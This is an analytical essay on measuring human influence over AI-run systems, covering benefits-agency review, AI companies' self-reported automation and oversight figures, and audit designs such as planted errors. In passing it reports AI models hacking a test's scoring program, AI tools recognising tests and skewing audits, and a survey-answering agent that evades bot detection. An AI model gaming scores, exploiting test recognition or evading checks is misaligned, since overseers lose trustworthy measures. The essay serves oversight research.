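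Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 disability claims a year. People have influence over this system if they can see what it decides and why, change how it decides, and reverse its decisions, and if they do so when it matters. As with building permits, what happens in practice may differ widely from the rules.

| Part of influence | What the rules might allow | What would show that it happens |
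|---|---|---|
| See | Claimants may ask why the agency refused them | Share of refused claimants who get reasons specific to their case |
| Change | The agency may alter the system's criteria | Weeks between an order to change a criterion and different decisions |
| Reverse | Caseworkers may overrule the system, and claimants may appeal | Share of wrong decisions that somebody overturns, and how long it takes |

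The obvious statistics don't measure these outcomes well. If ten caseworkers each spend 1,600 hours a year checking the system's decisions, they have almost ten minutes per claim. If the agency keeps only one of them, that person has 58 seconds. In both cases the agency can truthfully report that a human reviews every decision.

The share of decisions that caseworkers overturn is also hard to interpret. If they never overturn a correct decision, this share is

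$$\text{overturned} = e \times d$$

where $e$ is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong and $d$ is the share of those errors that caseworkers catch. A system that is wrong in 2% of cases, with caseworkers who catch half the errors, gives 1%. So does a system that is wrong in 20% of cases, with caseworkers who catch one error in twenty. The first agency leaves 1,000 wrong decisions standing and the second leaves 19,000.

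A single score can also hide who has the influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a conceptual paper, rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but says the number does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. In the benefits agency, a minister might be able to rewrite the criteria overnight while claimants have no way to appeal.

### Why influence might shrink

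*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

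Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and people can spend mainly because they earn wages. If AI replaces their labour, they lose that income and the power to strike. Firms that insist on close human oversight would also be slower than competitors that don't, and might go out of business.

Harmful ideas in a culture have had a natural limit, because communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail. An ideology that AI systems produce and spread would not depend on the survival of its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, but automated forces might not.

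Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. This would protect their income but make them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The argument is also about the future. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so this measure has not shown the decline they fear.

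Their argument still matters for index design, because they think the loss could be hard to see. Output could grow quickly and elections could continue while people gradually lost influence. They therefore propose tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that humans create. They concede that such figures often have no outside reference point. Most of these proposals also count what AI does, which is an imperfect guide to human influence. A firm that delegates half its decisions to AI may be able to take them back quickly, or it may have dismissed everyone who knew how to make them.

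### What AI companies report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper gives three sets of figures about the company's own operations: how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

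The first of these, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI had automated it. Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

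Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The company based its ratings on internal messages and documents, with help from its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

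The index measures how much of the work people have handed over, but not how much control they have kept. A supervisor at level 4 might reject half of what Claude produces or approve all of it unread.

The oversight figures come closer to measuring influence. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second automated system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review. About 50 a week reached a person, which is about one in every one to two million transcripts. Staff may also see agents' work in other ways, and a low number might mean that little went wrong.

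AI companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Alphabet says AI writes 50% of new code at Google. These numbers are easy to inflate. If engineers write 2,000 lines and AI writes 8,000, AI's share is 80%. If the AI uses 18,000 lines to do the same work, its share rises to 90%, although the engineers do as much as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. How often reviewers reject or rewrite Claude's code would therefore be a better measure of human influence than the share of code Claude writes.

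### Scores for companies and studies of conversations

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives an average score of 40 for the latest edition, published in December 2025. The average was 58 in 2024, though the two editions cover different sets of companies.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports and the index team wrote the other six. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that wrote their own reports scored above the average. Their higher scores may reflect open companies being more willing to take part, but a company that writes its own report can also make sure it covers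 every indicator.

A transparency score covers only the first part of influence, which is what people can see, and it assesses the developer, not the agency that uses the model. A company could disclose everything about a model that a benefits agency then uses in secret. An official register of the systems each agency uses would help reveal this, but it would not show whether caseworkers ever overrule those systems.

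*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at individuals instead of institutions, analysing real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are giving up their own judgement. In some, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seem to have followed word for word. In others, users treated the assistant as an authority. The potential for such disempowerment rose over time in data from user feedback, but the study could not establish why. Conversations can't fully show what people did afterwards.

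### Who has a reason to game these figures?

**Developers** hold most of the records and have motives both to overstate and to understate automation. A high degree of automation may impress investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company might prefer not to cross. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

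METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Given that range, a company could honestly argue for a figure on either side of the threshold, just as a finance ministry can choose the most convenient of several accepted methods. There is no evidence that Anthropic has manipulated its figures.

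Developers can also choose which figures to publish. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

**Agencies that deploy AI** would look better if people appeared to be in charge. A benefits agency could call the system's decisions "recommendations" and have a caseworker approve each one with a click. If an index rewarded overturned decisions, the agency could overturn trivial ones, such as a wrong payment date. If the index penalized appeals, the agency could make the appeal form harder to find.

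**Governments** could do what they have done with corruption laws and pass a right to human review without paying for reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, because officials can disobey, and because rival states are adopting it. A government might then want a high score for human influence while reducing that influence by handing more decisions to AI.

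**AI systems** that supply or score the data are a new kind of participant. A model can distort a score without any intention to do so, if it consistently misjudges some kinds of work. Suppose Claude correctly labels 90% of level 4 work but also puts 10% of the other work at level 4. If the true share is $t$, the reported share is

$$0.9t + 0.1(1-t) = 0.1 + 0.8t$$

A reported 26% would then mean a true share of 20%. But the same errors would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%. If the method was the same in both months, false labels must have been rare in February. They may have become more common since, as more work moved close to the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

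AI agents could conceivably also manipulate a measure deliberately. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation concluded that the attack, which took place during a test, seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked. AI agents may therefore target the scoring process, though nobody has shown that they have falsified a measure of human influence.

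### How does this differ from rating countries?

| | Country indices | Measures of AI-run systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rated units | 190 economies in Doing Business, 91 in PISA 2025 | 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one in the R&D Automation Index |
| Outside access | Interviewers can question firms and households, and satellites can photograph lights | Outsiders need the company's or agency's permission |
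| Speed of change | Institutions usually change over years | Work led by AI at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Who holds the records | Governments, but also firms, families and foreign researchers | Mostly the developer or the agency |

With so few companies rated, a change in one company's score can noticeably shift the average. If one of 13 companies raised its transparency score from 20 to 85, the average would rise by five points even if the other 12 scores stayed the same. It is also hard to tell what is normal when only one company publishes a figure.

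The share of work at Anthropic led by AI grew by about four percentage points a month, so a figure collected in February would have been badly out of date by August. Surveys run every three years, like B-READY's surveys of firms, would be nearly useless for tracking it.

Access is the largest difference, because a company can decide what outsiders learn about its research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

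METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which is a better argument than governments usually have for withholding data such as how long a building permit takes.

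Records of human influence over AI-run systems could be far better than the records behind most country indices. A benefits agency's software can log every decision, who reviewed it, how many seconds the review took and whether anything changed, whereas surveys of firms rely on respondents' memory. But the agency or its supplier decides what the software logs, how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

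## Which design features carry over to measures of human influence?

Design features that protect country indices work only under certain conditions, and some of those conditions don't hold for systems run by AI. For each feature, the table gives the condition that mattered most for countries, a verdict on whether the feature would work in a human-influence index, and its basis.

| Feature | What made it work for countries | Verdict | Basis |
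|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome indicators | Someone other than the government recorded the outcome | Carries over | Evidence from country indices |
| Secret, rotated questions | Nobody could predict the questions | Carries over with changes, as planted errors | Practice in airports and laboratories |
| Controlled sampling | An outsider drew the sample from a complete list | Carries over with changes | Analogy with school tests |
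| Several independent raters | Most of the raters' errors cancelled out | Fails if raters rely on the same AI models | Evidence for AI models, analogy for experts who use them |
| Vignettes | Raters understood the invented cases in the same way | Carries over with changes | Analogy |
| Independent surveys and checks | A second source lay outside the government's control | Carries over with changes for public agencies, fails for companies' internal work | Disputed evidence on surveys, otherwise analogy |
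| List experiments | Thousands of people took part | Fails in a single workplace, carries over with changes across many | Calculation and analogy |
| Selective disclosure | Details stayed unpredictable, but outsiders could check them later | Carries over with changes | Analogy |
| Uncertainty intervals | Readers or funders acted on them | Carries over with changes | Analogy with a weak record |

### Measuring what reviewers do

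Outcome indicators are at least as important in measures of human influence as in country indices, because a government can require human review as easily as it can outlaw bribery. But the agency being measured must not be the only one keeping the records behind them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, lists several signs of a real review, including that reviewers can do the task without the machine, have enough time, and record their own judgement before they see its recommendation. The last of these is hard to fake with a click. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency judge 500 randomly chosen claims before seeing the AI system's recommendations and disagree with it on 8% of them, but overturn only 1% of its decisions in their ordinary work. They are probably deferring to the system in many cases, whether or not it is right.

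An index should also measure how long a correction takes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose timing three steps: from an AI agent's action to an automated alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the alarm came within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that reported only the middle step could claim a response time of three minutes.

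### Two hundred planted errors

Suppose the agency's caseworkers review 10,000 AI decisions and overturn 300, or 3%. The agency could double that rate by telling them to change the payment date in another 300.

An auditor then secretly adds 200 invented claims to the queue, each with a decision the auditor knows is wrong. The caseworkers catch 60 of them, or 30%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/200}$, or 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 24 to 36%.

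Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies and cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples without seeing the known results. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

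The catch rate also makes the number of overturned decisions more informative. If all 300 overturned decisions were real errors, and caseworkers catch real errors as often as planted ones, the system made 300 / 0.30 = 1,000 errors, and 700 of them still stand. The two ends of the interval give a range of about 530 to 950 errors still standing. If the agency padded the count to 600, the estimated total would rise to 2,000 errors, which would make its AI system look worse.

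Caseworkers could raise the catch rate by overturning decisions at random, without reading them. But to get from 30% to 60%, they would have to overturn three sevenths of the decisions they now let through, or more than 4,000 real ones. The auditor can remove this benefit by subtracting the share of correct decisions that caseworkers overturn. The score would then fall from 0.30 to 0.17 (0.60 − 0.43).

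The easiest way left for the agency to game the measure is to find out which claims are fake. If a leak identified half of them, caseworkers could catch all of that half and 30% of the rest, which would raise the catch rate to 65% even though they were reviewing real claims no better than before. The auditor should therefore plant a few claims at a time throughout the year and tell as few of the agency's software staff as possible. The auditor must also cancel the planted claims that caseworkers miss, or the agency might pay people who don't exist.

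### What the planted errors miss

An auditor can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. If the system's summary of a claim leaves out a doctor's letter, refusing the claim may look correct to a caseworker who reads only the summary.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Pistillo and colleagues think tests with planted errors probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. In a very accurate system, planted errors might outnumber real ones and keep caseworkers unusually alert.

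Catching an error is only part of human influence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, holds that effective oversight requires detectable errors, overseers who can identify them, and interventions that work. A caseworker might catch and reverse a wrong refusal, only for the software to restore it overnight. The test also counts a decision as correct if it follows the agency's criteria, even harsh ones, so it doesn't measure whether anyone can change those criteria.

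The auditor can partly check for these problems by re-deciding a random sample of real claims after the caseworkers have finished. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do something similar by recording defects in randomly selected AI-generated work and when somebody found them. If the planted errors are typical, about 7% of the agency's decisions should still be wrong, or 28 in a sample of 400. If the auditor instead finds 48, the rate is 12%. Adding the 3% that caseworkers overturned gives a system error rate of 15%, so caseworkers catch only 20% of real errors, not 30%.

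### When the system recognises the test

According to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), advanced language models can tell tests from real use with accuracy well above chance, and recognising a test can change how they behave.

An AI tool that recognises planted errors could distort a test of human reviewers, because reviewers often see cases only after a tool has sorted or summarised them. If the tool recognised half of the invented claims and moved them to the top of the queue with a warning, the catch rate could reach 65% without a leak and without anyone at the agency intending it.

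The auditor could make the test harder to detect by altering copies of real claims instead of inventing new ones. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, took a similar approach when it tested companies' automated monitors by inserting failures into real records of AI agents' work. The auditor could also compare how often the tool flags planted errors with how often it flags the real errors found in the random sample. If it flagged 80% of the planted errors and 20% of the real ones, the published catch rate would be far too high, either because the tool had detected the test or because the planted errors were too easy to find.

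### Who chooses the cases?

An agency could leave some AI decisions off the auditor's list by calling them "recommendations", just as Catalan schools left pupils out of PISA. The auditor therefore needs a second record to compare with the list, such as the agency's payments and refusal letters. If these show 100,000 decided claims and the list contains 94,000, 6% are missing, which is more than PISA's limit for exclusions.

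An AI company's internal research leaves no such record, since no claimant receives a letter when one AI agent approves another's code. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally meant to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this check had been dropped from the scope by the end. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. A regulator could fix the scope before the audit begins, as PISA fixes its sampling rules before the test.

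### Would five experts still give five opinions?

If $n$ equally accurate raters make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Five raters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, they are worth only 1.2.

The higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which AI models from three companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

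Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and they also reveal errors that models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not make a better panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

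Researchers have also tried AI models as expert coders. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models answer 54 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. The answers' correlations with V-Dem's scores averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1. GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts in about 80% of countries, and Llama gave higher scores in 97%.

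Both models nearly matched the experts in countries where V-Dem's coders agreed with each other, and differed from them most where the coders disagreed. V-Dem's measurement model could have corrected for each model's bias if it had been equally strict or generous everywhere. Averaging the two models removed most of the difference, but only because one happened to be too strict and the other too generous. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody knows a model's bias in advance.

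Newer models have not solved the problem. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with 53 of the questions. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, reached a correlation of 0.63, the same as they calculated for GPT-4o, and the best of the new models reached 0.68. All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. This weakens the case made in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) for using models when a sudden shock disrupts ordinary expert surveys. For the same reason, models are a poor choice for rating AI-run systems, which can change within months.

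Human experts might still be independent if they don't simply adopt the models' answers. Spiro looked for signs of this among forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found none, but his study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and clearly outperformed all three models.

V-Dem may soon provide a more direct test. *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes giving V-Dem's coders AI-written background notes with references, which the coders would check and rank. Maerz and Weidmann plan an experiment during the coding for V-Dem's next edition. The notes would show outsiders what a rating is based on, which coders don't currently record. But if all five coders on a country read the same notes, they could all make the same mistake.

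The producer of a human-influence index could measure this danger by giving notes to a random half of its experts. If those experts agreed with each other more than the other half did, they might be better informed or might just be copying the notes. To help distinguish the two, the producer could include one false but harmless statement in the notes and correct it afterwards. If most of the experts who received the notes repeated the statement in their comments, the producer should count them as little more than one rater.

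### Vignettes that go out of date

One expert may take a vignette about "a caseworker who reviews every decision" to mean that the caseworker reads each case carefully, while another may assume approval in batches, and the usual interpretation may change as AI systems take on more work. Vignettes should keep their meaning longer if they describe what happens to people, such as a woman who loses her benefit by mistake, gets a specific reason within five days and has her money back within three weeks.

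The producer would still have to replace some vignettes as systems change. To keep the scores comparable, experts could rate old and new vignettes in the same year, but each such link adds some error. If one link has a standard error of 0.1 points, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.3 points (0.1 × √9), which might hide a slow decline in human influence.

Vignettes also create a new source of error, because an expert can have a language model rate them in seconds. If she then rates the real agency herself, she breaks the assumption of response consistency, which is that she judges the vignettes and the agency by the same standard. The producer would then correct her ratings for the model's strictness instead of her own. An inspector could compare several agencies more reliably by planting similar errors at each, because the comparison would not depend on anyone's opinion of an invented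 case.

### Who is answering the survey?

Surveys of citizens are a good way to check whether an agency explains its decisions, but AI can now fill them in. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers online surveys. It evaded the usual detection methods 99.8% of the time.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood did not show that such an agent could survive on a survey company's panel. The agent would have to keep a credible identity and history without anybody's help, and avoid checks for suspicious patterns across many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies.

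A study funded by Prolific supports them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Westwood noted the company's financial interest and said outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector.

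People may also use AI to help them answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have used AI, but the figure is a good reason to prefer multiple-choice questions or a conversation.

The dispute is mostly about panels that people join for money, which a human-influence index doesn't need. An auditor could draw claimants at random from the agency's full list, send each a letter with a single-use code, and phone some of them to confirm their answers. Without such precautions, a few false answers could matter. If 40% of claimants received a specific reason, but machines wrote 5% of the answers and always said "yes", the survey estimate would be 43%. With 2,000 respondents, that three-point error is almost three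 times the standard error.

Some claimants may let an AI assistant deal with the agency for them and not know whether the agency gave a reason. The survey should count these claimants separately, because people who never see an explanation have little influence, even if their assistant receives one.

### Staff who fear for their jobs

Employees know whether people actually review decisions, but they may be afraid to speak up, like the World Bank staff who knew data had been altered. A list experiment could protect caseworkers by mixing "I have approved decisions I had not read" with harmless statements about work and asking only how many of the statements are true for them.

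Most workplaces are too small for a list experiment. If 300 caseworkers took part and their counts varied as much as those in past list experiments, the standard error would be $\sqrt{1.05/150 + 0.75/150}$, or about 11 points. An estimate that 40% approve decisions unread would have an interval from roughly 19 to 61%. With 9,000 caseworkers in 30 agencies, the standard error would fall to 2 points, but the result would describe the agencies as a group. It could show that unread approvals are common, but not which agency is worst.

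Tossing coins to hide individual answers would be more precise, with a standard error of about 6 points for 300 people. But some careful caseworkers would have to say "yes" to a statement that could get them dismissed, and they might refuse. With either method, the auditor should run the survey and keep individual answers from the employer.

Employees might also undercount, as people seemed to do in the Russian experiments, so the auditor should include a placebo statement and treat its result as a warning sign, not as part of the score.

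### What to publish, and for how long it holds

When an auditor plants errors, the producer could publish what counts as an error, how many claims the auditor plants and how the auditor chooses them, but keep the claims and their timing secret. PISA similarly publishes its method but keeps its questions secret.

Publishing old planted claims as examples, as PISA does with some of its questions, would be risky because developers might train later AI models on them. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the newer models in their study may have partly recalled V-Dem's published ratings. A producer could instead show old claims to outside researchers who agree to keep them confidential. The researchers could check that the planted decisions were wrong and that no agency had received easier ones.

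Uncertainty intervals would need to expire when the conditions of the test change. The interval of 24 to 36% describes a particular group of caseworkers using a particular AI system, and it would no longer apply if the agency installed a new model or dismissed half of the caseworkers the next day. The producer should publish the dates of the test and the version of the system, and withdraw the score after a major change until the auditor has repeated the test.

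Intervals have a weak record of discouraging governments from chasing ranks, but a regulator could build them into a rule. Suppose an agency may use AI for benefit decisions only if the lower end of the interval for its reviewers' catch rate is at least 25%. If the reviewers caught 60 of 200 planted errors, the agency would narrowly fail. If they caught 240 of 800, the catch rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 27% to 33% and the agency would pass. An agency with good reviewers would therefore have a reason to ask for more testing.
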